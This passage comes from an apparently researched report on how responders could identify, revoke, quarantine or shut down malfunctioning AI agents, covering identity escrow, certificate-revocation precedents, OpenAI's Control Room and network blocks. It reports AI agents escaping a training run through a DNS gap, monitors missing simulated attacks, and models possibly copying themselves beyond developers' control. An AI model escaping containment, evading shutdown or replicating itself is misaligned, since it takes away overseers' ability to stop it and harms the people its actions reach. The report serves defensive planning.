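| 2 of 2 | 64% | 0.25% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | Under 0.0001% |

Requiring any three of five trustees is both faster and safer than relying on a single trustee. The advantage in the last column mostly disappears if all five trustees answer to one government or run the same software, because one bad order or one software flaw could then affect them all.

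### The Clipper chip

The best-known attempt at escrow was the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993. It encrypted the contents of telephone calls but gave the police a way to decrypt them. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts what happened. Blaze worked at AT&T, the only company that built a full product around the chip.

Before two chips could start an encrypted call, each sent the other a 128-bit access field containing its serial number, the key for that call encrypted with its permanent key, and a 16-bit checksum. Police who intercepted the field could read the serial number and take it to two escrow agencies, each of which held half of that chip's permanent key. The combined halves were the key itself, unlike the trustees' answers in the example above, so one request was enough for police to decrypt every call they had intercepted from that chip.

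In 1994 Blaze showed that users could evade this. The receiving chip refused to decrypt a call unless the access field looked valid, but it could check only the field's checksum. It didn't know the sender's permanent key, so it couldn't tell whether the locked call key was genuine. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random fields until the chip accepted one. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the police couldn't use the field to decrypt it. The US standards institute replied that the system had met its basic objective, according to *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), a mailing-list copy of its statement.

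Like the receiving chip, the travel forum has to accept an encrypted identity that it cannot read. If the check is weak, a malicious operator can send nonsense, and the trustees will discover this only in an emergency. The zero-knowledge proof is meant to prevent this by making a false field infeasible to produce. Kilian and Petrank gave only informal security arguments for their protocols, so a real system should rely on later schemes with formal proofs and thorough testing.

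Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a sound access field. The database of keys would have been an attractive target, and the chip's special hardware made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free. The government gave up on Clipper by the end of the decade. Police turned out to need the chip less than they had feared. The wiretap report for 2010 listed encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it didn't prevent police from getting evidence in any of them. Investigators may likewise have less need for escrowed operators' names, because they can often get the names from a deployer, a payment record or the logs of the agent's own activity.

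### Which objections carry over

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson and colleagues, 1997) and *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson and colleagues, 2015) set out the general case against escrow. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) groups the objections into three: escrow creates a concentrated target for attackers, adds dangerous complexity, and sets a precedent that other governments will follow.

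Escrow creates a concentrated target for attackers, which is as much of a problem for identities as for messages. Anyone who obtained three trustees' shares could name the operator behind any record the services had kept. Replacing the shares would protect future visits, but the thief could still read old records. The scheme improves on Clipper because the trustees don't need a growing database of users' keys.

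The problem of complexity carries over too, as Blaze's finding suggests, since every service would have to check the proofs correctly. The precedent may be the most serious of the three problems. If one country's courts can have an operator identified, other countries will ask for the same power, and the trustees cannot use the mathematics to judge which requests are legitimate.

Some objections to key escrow apply mainly to message contents. Many messaging programs delete the key for each conversation so that someone who later steals a phone cannot decrypt old messages. Escrowing those keys would remove this protection, but escrowing an identity would not. Both callers also have a reason to avoid key escrow, because neither benefits from it. Kilian and Petrank observe that identity escrow benefits at least the service, which can refuse a visitor who does not take part.

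Escrowed identities can do harm even though they contain no messages. The forum already has the 300 posts, so naming Duval links her to everything she had her agent write there.

### China's two-agency system

The most developed escrow for AI agents is a national system in China that He and colleagues describe in a July 2026 paper. They planned to open it to the public in the third quarter of 2026, and the paper contains no data on its use. They work for organisations that built or run the system, and the lead author's company owns shares in the joint venture that operates it.

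The system splits information about people and their agents between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity once, including a face scan, and sends a reference number to the State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency. The center links that number to the person's agents without learning the person's name, and the ministry never sees the agents. Each agent gives services proof that it belongs to a verified person. The agents run on their operators' own machines, so no assistant company could reveal the name instead.

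To trace an agent, a legal authority compels the center to disclose the reference number, then compels the ministry to match it to a person. This is the two-of-two rule from the earlier table, enforced by agencies instead of cryptography. He et al. concede that a state able to compel both agencies can name anyone, and that no technical control would block an improper request. They also concede that a cryptographic threshold would resist abuse better, but they reject it because it would require rebuilding the national identity service, managing keys across many institutions and relying on enough trustees being available, and because the state would probably appoint the trustees anyway.

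Each agency can log its own step, but anyone who combined the two logs could identify people, so no auditor can follow a trace from start to finish. The system also does not notify the person it identifies. Anyone harmed by an agent has to go through the authorities to learn who runs it.

Even a correct trace may lead to the wrong person. He et al. expect a market in people who are paid or coerced to enrol, and one face scan lets such a person register any number of agents. A trace also cannot distinguish sub-agents that share a parent's key. The center can link all of one person's agents into a single profile without knowing the person's name.

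Enrolment was voluntary when He and colleagues wrote, although a service can refuse agents without a proof. Enrolment may become mandatory. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported in June 2026 that China's market regulator intends to eventually make its standards on agent identity codes mandatory. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that officials issued more than 2,000 such codes a month later and described them as traceable. It is unclear how these codes relate to the two-agency system.

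Operators could instead decide what to reveal. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes selective disclosure, in which an agent shows an auditor only the attributes the audit requires. This avoids trustees, but it helps little when the operator is hostile or does not answer, which is when responders are most likely to need the name.

### Checking on the people who open identities

Secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem in US electronic surveillance, where courts often seal cases and forbid companies to tell the people affected. Frankle and colleagues propose that judges, police and companies publish a cryptographic commitment to each step, which fixes what the record contains without revealing it. The parties then prove in zero knowledge, without revealing the records, that their steps are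 consistent, for example that a company handed over only what a judge had ordered. Courts can also compute joint statistics without showing each other their cases. The researchers built an implementation and found it efficient enough for the whole federal court system.

Escrow trustees could use the same method, refusing any request whose court order had no commitment in the public log. It might also reduce the auditing problem in China's system. The two agencies could prove to an auditor that every reference number disclosed matched one lookup under one order, without revealing whose number it was. That would expose unauthorised traces, but it would not show whether the orders were justified.

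*Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (Kohlweiss and Miers, 2015) describes a scheme that lets users check cryptographically, after the fact, whether the authorities traced them, so notice doesn't depend on an official remembering to send it. Kohlweiss and Miers argue that detecting abuse is enough to deter mass surveillance, but detection is less help to a single operator whose name has already reached a stalker. The scheme also relies on suspects coming back after they raise suspicion, and an agent that services have cut off may never return.

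### How long an opening would take

How much the delay matters depends on how soon responders need the name. In the earlier example, 1,000 faulty agents contact 6,000 services an hour, and a cut-off takes effect after 25 minutes, but 10 percent of services ignore it, so 600 contacts an hour continue. Suppose the agents run on Duval's own computers, so nobody else can stop them, and police need two hours to reach her once they have her name. The times to obtain the name are rough guesses.

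| Procedure | Time to get the name | Time until police reach her | Contacts in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge issues a warrant in office hours, then trustees open | 3 days | 74 h | 44,400 |
| Judge on call, then trustees open | 3 h | 5 h | 3,000 |
| Trustees on duty decide by themselves | 1 h | 3 h | 1,800 |
| Trustees' computers open at once, court reviews later | 15 min | 2 h 15 min | 1,350 |

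An ordinary warrant is too slow here, but the other three procedures differ by less than three hours. Opening the escrow at once is only 45 minutes faster than going through the panel of trustees, because finding Duval takes most of the time.

Opening the escrow at once also removes the main reason for having trustees, because someone with a forged request would get the operator's name before anyone had checked the request. When someone's life is in danger and only the operator can help, the best arrangement therefore looks like a panel on duty, with a court reviewing each decision within a day or two.

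Most incidents do not need such a panel, because once the agent has stopped, there is time for a judge to approve the request first. The 2026 incidents include no example of responders needing an escrowed name, since OpenAI ran the agents itself.

A panel that can answer within an hour would also be expensive. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least five people, so five trustees would need about 25 in total, perhaps for a handful of genuine requests a year. On-call staff would cost less, but more of them would miss the half-hour target.

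## What harm could mass revocation do, and how could it be abused?

Mass revocation could stop thousands of working agents for every faulty one, and some might be halfway through a payment or a hospital transfer. It could also let criminals, competitors and governments disable other people's agents by sending or forging a revocation order. Safeguards can reduce both dangers, and most would delay a cut-off by only minutes.

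### Most flagged agents may be sound

Suppose a million agents run the same version of an assistant, and 100 of them malfunction. A detector catches 99 percent of the faulty agents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It flags 99 faulty agents and about 1,000 sound ones, so only about 9 percent of its flags are correct. Sound agents outnumber faulty ones by about 10,000 to one, so even this low error rate produces mostly false flags.

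If a second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would flag only 99 of the 1,099 flagged agents again, 98 of them faulty and one sound. But tests often make the same mistakes. For example, both may take an agent that compares prices on hundreds of sites for a runaway. In *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small laboratory study from November, an automatic defence wrongly revoked a legitimate agent.

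Cutting off the whole version instead stops all 100 faulty agents and 999,900 working ones. Let H be the harm that one malfunctioning agent does before somebody repairs the fault, C the cost of stopping one sound agent, and q the chance that an agent that works now will malfunction before the repair. Extending the cut-off from the flagged agents to the whole version is worthwhile roughly when

qH > C

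The table uses invented values of €5,000 for H and €5 for C.

| Response | Faulty agents left running | Sound agents stopped | Total harm if no other agent fails | Total harm if 1% of the others would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | €500,000 | €50.5 million |
| Cut off flagged agents | 1 | 1,000 | €10,000 | €50.0 million |
| Cut off the whole version | 0 | 999,900 | €5.0 million | €5.0 million |

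If the fault is confined to 100 agents, perhaps because they all read the same malicious web page, the wide cut does 500 times as much harm as the narrow cut. If the fault is in the shared model and 1 percent of the other agents would also fail, the wide cut does a tenth as much harm as the narrow cut. The two do equal harm when about 0.1 percent of the other agents would fail.

Responders won't know q at the start, but they can estimate it from the failure rate. If 100 agents in a million fail in the first hour and the rate stays the same, q reaches 0.1 percent after about ten hours. Responders could cut off the flagged agents at once and widen the order only if the repair will take longer than those ten hours. If the detector keeps running and stops each new failure after a tenth of the harm, the limit rises to about 100 hours.

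Without a detector, responders must choose between doing nothing and stopping everything. If only the 100 agents are faulty, stopping everything is justified when H is more than 10,000 times C, or €50,000 here. An agent that can shut down a hospital's systems might cause more harm than that, but one that books too many hotel rooms probably wouldn't.

The formula also treats every interruption as equally harmful. Most interruptions do almost no harm but a few do a lot, and responders may not know which are which.

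### DigiCert's 24 hours

DigiCert issues certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. In July 2024 it had to revoke 83,267 of them, belonging to 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*.

The fault was minor. Customers can prove that they control a web domain by adding a random value from DigiCert to the domain's public records. One version of this method requires an underscore before the value so that it can never match a real address. After a redesign that began in 2019, DigiCert's system sometimes left out the underscore. In its notice to customers, DigiCert (2024) called the odds of a match "practically negligible". But the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of certificate issuers and browser makers, required DigiCert to revoke the certificates within 24 hours. If it refused, browsers could stop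 trusting its certificates.

The revocation was hard to justify by the test above because q was close to zero. The better argument for a strict rule is that issuers would otherwise excuse their own mistakes. Google's Chrome team said during the incident that it had already raised concerns about late revocations becoming routine.

*DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), a report by a DigiCert employee on Mozilla's public bug tracker, gives the timeline. DigiCert reported the fault at 02:17 UTC on July 29 and emailed customers at 22:36, after spending about 20 hours identifying the certificates and preparing the emails. Some customers thought the email was phishing, and many did not see it within 24 hours. Most had no software to replace certificates automatically. CISA's *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) warned that the revocations could temporarily disrupt websites, services and applications.

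Alegeus Technologies, a DigiCert customer, runs benefits portals for US companies. It sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract and obtained a temporary restraining order that postponed the replacement of its certificates by up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. Such an order holds a situation in place until a court can consider it fully. The court issued it about 20 hours after DigiCert's email, before the deadline had passed.

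Within an hour of receiving the order, DigiCert gave itself up to 120 hours to revoke all the certificates. It meant to reserve the delay for customers in exceptional circumstances, such as operators of critical infrastructure. DigiCert (2024) said these operators could not replace all their certificates in time without interrupting critical services. But it had been refusing all requests for delay, so it had not recorded who needed one. Once customers heard that delays were possible, many reported exceptional circumstances. On August 1 the staff gave up sorting the requests and extended the deadline for everyone who had not finished. DigiCert revoked the last website certificates on August 3.

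An issuer of agent credentials could avoid some of this by recording in advance which agents do critical work and what would replace them. It would have to check operators' claims, because every operator has a reason to call its agents critical. In the same thread, a member of the Chrome team suggested that an issuer that had verified a website in three independent ways might not need to revoke the certificate if one of them proved faulty. Agents could likewise keep working if a second, independent check of their software still held.

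One commenter argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything before telling anybody, which would have left no time for a lawsuit. That would have been reckless for certificates that weren't harming anyone. Revoking without notice makes more sense for an agent that is doing damage, since the damage continues during any notice period.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software, and withdrew it 78 minutes later (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). By then it had reached enough machines to cause a worldwide outage. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024).

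The update was a set of detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new rules required 21 input values but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value. The company's tests missed this because they accepted anything in the 21st position.

CrowdStrike releases its ordinary software to its own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers can stay one or two versions behind. Its detection rules went through a separate channel, built for speed, that had no such stages. CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a small test group and then to wider groups, waiting after each step, and lets customers choose when and where to install it.

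Many companies' software would also apply a cut-off order for agents within minutes, so a small error could be just as damaging. For example, a service might apply the earlier rule "refuse TripKit below release 2.6" with software that reads release numbers as decimals. It would treat release 2.10 as 2.1 and refuse it, although 2.10 is newer than 2.6 and has the repair. Every agent updated to that release would lose access at that service.

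Issuers could also test orders in stages, for example by sending an order to 1 percent of services for five minutes, then to 10 percent for another five, then to all of them. In the earlier example, where 1,000 faulty agents make 6,000 contacts an hour, the two stages would allow about 945 contacts that an immediate order would have prevented. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for catching an error that might stop a million agents. Letting each service choose when to apply the order would allow more contacts, because faulty agents could keep using any service that waited.

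Withdrawing the CrowdStrike update did not repair the machines that had already crashed, because staff needed direct access to each one to fix it. By July 29, about 99 percent of the company's Windows installations were back online. An issuer could lift a mistaken revocation remotely, which should make recovery faster, but could not restore the work the agents had been doing.

### Interrupted work

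The CrowdStrike outage suggests how a sudden, widespread stop could affect hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) scanned the internet-facing systems of 2,232 US hospitals before, during and after the outage. They detected disruptions at 759 hospitals, or 34 percent. Of the 1,098 services that went down, they classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for medical images, fetal monitoring and transfers between hospitals. Of the outages detected on hospital networks, 58 percent ended within six hours and about 8 percent lasted more than 48 hours.

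The researchers measured from outside, so they could not see whether patients were harmed or whether staff worked around a failure. But they note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without critical systems, and that doing so is associated with more medical errors. The risk from losing agents depends on what the agents do. A hospital could probably manage without an agent that drafts letters, but it might struggle if agents assigned beds and nobody had kept the old procedure.

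Freezing one account can disable other services that rely on it. In November 2026, the developer Ed Andersen wrote that his Google Payments account froze when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), the freeze cut off his advertising income, which in turn stopped his YouTube channel from earning money. If Claire Duval's agent lost its credential after paying for her flight to Lisbon but before booking her room, she would arrive with nowhere to stay.

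Migrations, in which an agent moves data from one system to another, are harder to interrupt safely. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer accounts to a new database in batches. If the issuer revokes the agent's credential in the middle of a batch, some accounts will be in the old database, some in the new one, and a few may be in both. Whoever takes over must find out where each account is.

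Quarantine could prevent much of this. A service could let the agent finish or reverse its current batch but not start another. This would be reasonable in a wide cut-off, where almost all the agents are sound. It would not be reasonable for an agent that has clearly malfunctioned, since its last batch may be the faulty one, so another system would have to finish the work from the agent's saved progress. The delay before an agent stops would last only as long as one batch, so an agent that works in one-minute batches could stop much sooner than one that moves everything at once.

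In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, DigiCert executive Brian Trzupek advises companies to divide their agents into small groups and give each agent workload its own identity. Revoking one identity then does less damage because the other workloads keep running.

### Forged and bought signals

In 2017 the security researcher Hanno Böck tested how easily a stranger could have a certificate revoked. Each certificate has a private key that its owner keeps secret, and issuers must revoke the certificate within 24 hours if the key leaks. *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key* (2017) describes how Böck sent issuers forged keys for websites he had set up himself. Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, revoked the certificate. Comodo was not fooled by the forged key it received, according to SecurityWeek. Symantec said it had corrected how it matched keys to certificates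 and was reviewing how it communicated with certificate owners when somebody else requests a revocation, according to Lifehacker Australia.

To check a leak report properly, the issuer asks the person who sent it to sign a random message with the key, then tests the signature against the certificate. Only somebody who has the key can pass, and the test takes a fraction of a second. The same check would work for a report that someone has stolen an agent's key.

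Reports of bad behaviour are harder to verify. If agents sign their web requests, a service can attach the signed request to its report, and the issuer can confirm that the agent sent it. This works only if the signature covers the content of the request. Even then, the service may have provoked the behaviour by giving the agent malicious instructions.

Criminals could also pay to have an agent disabled, either by bribing an employee of the issuer or by buying a forged request from people who already sell forged emergency requests for customer data. The usual defence is two-party approval, in which a second person or organisation must confirm an order before it takes effect. This works best if the second party has its own evidence, because an approver who sees only the first party's summary does little more than delay the order.

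Two-party approval would be too slow if the second party were asleep. A sensible compromise is to let one party order a short quarantine of a single agent, and to require two for a longer quarantine or one that covers a whole version. A bribed employee acting alone could then stop an agent for half an hour but not for a week.

### Reports from competitors

A rival company has a reason to report an agent that is working properly. In the website certificate system, reports that lead to a revocation can come from customers, software suppliers and other third parties (Unmitigated Risk, *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations*, 2024). Agents would need a similarly open system, because the services that suffer harm are often the only ones to see it. Amazon's dispute with Meta over Muse affected only Amazon's own site. With a shared reporting system, a company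 in such a dispute could try to have an agent refused everywhere.

Issuers can misuse revocation too. In the thread that Rowley opened, DigiCert opposed letting issuers revoke without a reason and said that some issuers had tried to use revocation to keep customers. An issuer of agent credentials might threaten to revoke those of a deployer that planned to switch to a competitor.

Requiring reports from three unrelated services would make false reports harder to organise, although a determined rival could set up several companies. The requirement could also delay revocation by up to 30 minutes for a single agent that contacts a new service every ten minutes. A group of 1,000 agents would reach three services almost at once.

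The deployer can also throttle the agent when a report arrives and stop it only after somebody has reviewed the report. This limits the damage if the report is true and delays the operator's work somewhat if it is false.

### Pressure on issuers

Governments can press issuers to revoke credentials for reasons unrelated to safety. DigiCert's standard agreement, which a participant quoted in the same thread, lets the company revoke a certificate without notice if its owner appears on a government list of prohibited people or organisations. Sanctions law may leave an issuer little choice. But if one issuer served most agents in a country, a government could block a news organisation's or a charity's agents with a single order, and the order suspending Fable 5 shows how quickly a company may have to comply.

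Operators would be safer if they could get credentials from several issuers in different countries, but an operator whose agents were dangerous could do the same to escape a ban.

Published logs of revocation orders would make pressure on issuers visible. An issuer could automatically record each order's time, rule, reason and source, and the number of agents affected, without delaying the order. Some details might have to be published later, since a rule such as "refuse TripKit below 2.6" could help attackers find the fault. A government might also forbid the issuer to mention its order. The issuer could then publish a cryptographic commitment to the order, as Frankle and colleagues proposed for surveillance orders, and reveal the contents later.

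Pressure can also keep a faulty agent running. After the Alegeus case, some people in the certificate industry feared that court orders blocking revocation would become routine. CA/B Forum's slides *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) quote a warning that customers could use such orders "en masse" to get around security controls. The slides propose that issuers object to the orders in court, seek sanctions and publish the names of customers who obtain them. DigiCert had already refused to ban such customers because a ban would conflict with a policy Mozilla was planning. It had also refused to treat a lawsuit as a breach of contract because it did not think it could restrict people's right to go to court.

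DigiCert's view seems right, because a court is one of the few places where an operator can challenge an issuer. But a seven-day court order that kept the 1,000 faulty agents running would let them make about a million contacts. The damage would be smaller if the order applied only to the issuer, since each service could still refuse the agents itself.

### What the safeguards cost in speed

The table uses invented delays to estimate how many more contacts the same 1,000 agents could make under each safeguard than under an immediate and complete cut-off.

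| Safeguard | Assumption | Extra contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval | Second party answers in 10 minutes | 1,000 |
| Throttling first | Each agent limited to one new service an hour during a 30-minute review | 500 |
| Throttling until the second party answers | Same limit, 10 minutes | 167 |
| Expiry date | Quarantine ends an hour before anyone renews it | 6,000 |
| Published log | Software publishes each order automatically | 0 |
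| Appeal afterwards | Agents stay cut off until someone decides | 0 |

Combining the throttle with two-party approval has much smaller drawbacks than approval alone. Letting quarantines expire does little harm if somebody is paying attention, but much more if nobody renews a quarantine that is still needed.

A 2026 bug at Discord, a messaging platform, shows why expiry dates are useful. When Discord's software flags an image, it is supposed to pause the user's uploads until a person has reviewed the image. The bug instead banned the whole account, and the ban stayed in place even after reviewers had cleared the user. It affected about 8,200 accounts from May, plus 200 more in one weekend, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates Discord's public admission to July 7. If each ban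 had expired after a day unless a reviewer renewed it, the bug would have done far less harm.

Appeals do not delay the cut-off, but they can be slow for the people who need them. Google wrongly suspended the developer Noah Dunnagan's account on November 28, 2026, and told him that a bot might have created it, according to TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. Google restored the account within a day, but by then his complaint had reached millions of people and a Google DeepMind employee had promised to fix the problem. Most users have only an appeal form, as Sharma points out. At Meta, the only way to appeal a mistaken ban is often through more AI, according to Constantin's *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026). An appeal does little good if the system that reviews it makes the same mistakes as the one that issued the ban.

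Reviewing appeals one by one would not work after a wide cut-off. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 1,000 sound agents in the first example would take about 167 hours, which a team of 20 could finish in little more than a working day. Reviewing all 999,900 would take about 167,000 hours, so the issuer would need to let a few operators challenge the rule on behalf of everyone it affects.

Compensating operators whose sound agents lost work need not delay a revocation order, because payment would come after the incident, but the prospect of paying might make an issuer hesitate. If an issuer owed €5 for each sound agent it stopped and nothing for harm it failed to prevent, it would do best financially by never ordering a wide revocation. If it owed nothing in either case, it would have little reason to keep its orders narrow. DigiCert faced pressure from both sides, since Alegeus sued it over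 revoking certificates and browsers could have punished it for waiting.

A fund that all deployers pay into could compensate operators without making the issuer pay for honest mistakes. The issuer would still be liable for careless or dishonest orders. At €5 an agent, cutting off every agent on a version with about a million agents would cost the fund about €5 million.

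## What can compute and network shutdown do that revoking credentials cannot?

Shutting down the computers that run an agent's model stops the agent at every service at once, including services that never check credentials. Blocking an agent's network connection can contain it even if its deployer refuses to help. Revoking a credential does neither, because it only leads services to refuse the agent. But a shutdown requires someone who controls the right machine or connection, and responders may have nobody to ask if the agent runs on private hardware. For those agents, the only practical option is often to have services refuse them.

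### Three places to stop an agent

An agent works in a loop in which the scaffold sends a prompt to the model, the model generates text (a step called inference), and the scaffold turns the text into a request to a service. Responders can break the loop at the service, at the computers that run inference, or on the network between them.

| | Services the agent uses | Computers that run the model | Network |
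|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Each relying service | Deployer, model developer or cloud company | Deployer, internet provider, hosting company or domain registry |
| What it stops | Access to that service | All further output from the model | Traffic on the blocked route |
| Speed after an order | A second to an hour, depending on how the service checks | 35 seconds in OpenAI's research systems, hours for Fable 5 in June | Quick on a company's own network, slow if it needs a court or another country |
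| How selective | One agent, if it has its own credential | One job at OpenAI, elsewhere often a whole model or customer account | Often everything behind one address or domain |
| What it misses | Agents with other people's credentials, and services that check nothing | Agents on other machines, and work already under way | Agents with another route out |

Turning off one server is rarely enough because powerful AI systems run across many computers, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI had this problem with its July shutdown.

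### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has since built a central system through which it can stop any research job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on November 9, 2026, the system tracks every research task that uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing.

When a researcher starts a job, its code requests an identifier from Control Room. The job sends this identifier with every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room before it answers. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends the identifier to Control Room, and every engine then refuses the job's requests for any model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) also reports that OpenAI requires every research job involving agents to have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.

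This is revocation inside one company. OpenAI issues the identifier and runs the engines that check it, so it doesn't need anyone else to refuse the job. The identifier also lets OpenAI stop only the faulty job. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, one job can use several engines and one engine can serve several jobs. Shutting down an engine would therefore stop unrelated work and might leave part of the faulty job running. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had instead paused frontier models in its research clusters for whole classes of runs, including those that could execute code.

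OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, while nearly all research inference passes through a few shared code paths. A job with broken code therefore can't ignore the order. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines started without the check, by accident or on purpose.

The delay is at most 35 seconds. It occurs because engines reuse cached authorisations for a short time so that Control Room can handle the traffic. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. In the earlier example of 1,000 faulty agents, 35 seconds allows about 58 contacts, so the remaining delay hardly matters.

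The 35 seconds exclude detection and decision, which matter much more. In OpenAI's summary, the 35 seconds start at "a decision to intervene", but in its fuller wording, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, they start when Control Room receives the instruction. Under OpenAI's August targets, detection and decision could take an hour, and 35 seconds is about 1 percent of that.

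Control Room might have shortened the September training run, which continued for about two and a half hours after a person began reviewing the alert. If the reviewer had ordered a stop at once and Control Room had carried it out, the run would have ended about 19 minutes after the agent got out. But staff were confused about whether the run should stop, and a faster switch doesn't settle that question. Control Room also allows the monitor to send the order itself, which would settle it. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

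An automatic stop depends on a monitor to trigger it. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, according to Axios. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. A 35-second switch would not have stopped the attacks that the monitoring missed. The research organisation METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. These results come from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so its current monitoring may be better.

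If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it is working again. OpenAI applied this rule to research on its frontier models at launch and planned to extend it to other research within days. Failing closed is easier to justify here than at a hospital or an airline, because an outage delays OpenAI's research but doesn't strand customers.

Control Room stops only a model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running without it. A program an agent started earlier could therefore continue, because it may no longer need the model. Responders would still have to remove any accounts and containers the agents had created, as they did in July.

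The system also covers only research. OpenAI says its customer-facing infrastructure is more centralised and can already take models down quickly, but it gives no times. All the figures come from OpenAI, and nobody has published an independent test. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms.

### Products for other companies

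Several vendors sell similar controls to companies that run agents on their own systems. CrowdStrike's kill switch combines the compute and network layers. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, confines each agent to an isolated environment and, like the Sentry design, can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the platform does this from separate hardware. Otherwise, an agent that took over its own machine could disable the control.

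Salesforce's MuleSoft has an Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it".

These are the vendors' own claims, and the products protect only the companies that install them. If a stranger's agent floods a forum, the forum can't use these products to stop the agent at its source.

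### Cutting the connection

A network block is most useful if it is in place before anything goes wrong, because then nobody has to detect the incident or order a shutdown. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with its models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. But one overlooked route defeats such a block. The September agent got out through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses.

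On the open internet, the closest precedents are operations against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that take instructions from their controllers' servers. Police or companies seize the servers, or the domain names that lead to them, to cut off contact with the hijacked computers. Once a seizure starts, it quickly affects many computers, but the botnets often come back.

| Network | Action | Reported effect | Return |
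|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | Microsoft and partners, with a US court order, October 2020 | 120 of 128 known servers disabled in about a week | Kept operating, and helped rebuild Emotet a year later |
| Emotet | Police in several countries, January 2021 | Police took over the servers | November 2021, after about ten months |
| Qakbot | FBI and partners, August 2023 | FBI redirected and cleaned infected computers, having identified more than 700,000 | December 2023, after less than four months |
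| Lumma Stealer | Microsoft and partners, May 2025 | About 2,300 domains seized or blocked | Near its former level by July 2025, according to the security firm Trend Micro |

The ten months without the Emotet botnet were still useful, and even a few days' pause would give responders time to trace a faulty agent. Botnets like Emotet came back because people rebuilt them. Perhaps nobody will want to rebuild an agent that malfunctioned by accident, so a network shutdown could work better against accidents than it has against criminals.

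A botnet needs its controllers' servers, just as Claire Duval's agent needs the developer's model. The comparison does not extend to an agent that carries its own model. Seizing a domain would cut off such an agent only from whatever it reached through that domain.

Responders also could not simply turn off the whole internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND considers three last resorts against an AI that has spread around the world: a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse disables electronics, and specialised software that hunts the AI. He finds none of them dependable, and all three could do enormous damage. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, so a full shutdown would need almost all of their owners to cooperate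 and would also cut the responders' own communications.

So it matters how easily an AI could reach machines outside its developer's control. *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models could do many of the separate steps needed to copy themselves, but struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. That result is now old, and *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an October 2026 article by Anthropic's red team, the staff who test its models for dangerous abilities, which suggests that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If so, cloud companies would have less power to stop such copies, because the copies would not need to rent a server.

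### An agent that uses stolen human credentials

Suppose a faulty agent has obtained Duval's password for the hotel platform and is cancelling other guests' bookings through a flaw in the site. It shows no agent ID, so revoking one would not stop it. The hotel can disable Duval's password and end her sessions, which protects the hotel but locks her out until she proves who she is. Other services have to do the same for any accounts the agent has taken there.

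Shutting down compute works best here, because the agent needs its model whatever password it uses, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But it is hard to find out whose machines to stop. If the hotel's logs contain only an IP address at a large cloud company, the cloud company may be able to identify the customer and suspend its servers. The hotel can also block the address, but the cloud company's other customers may share it.

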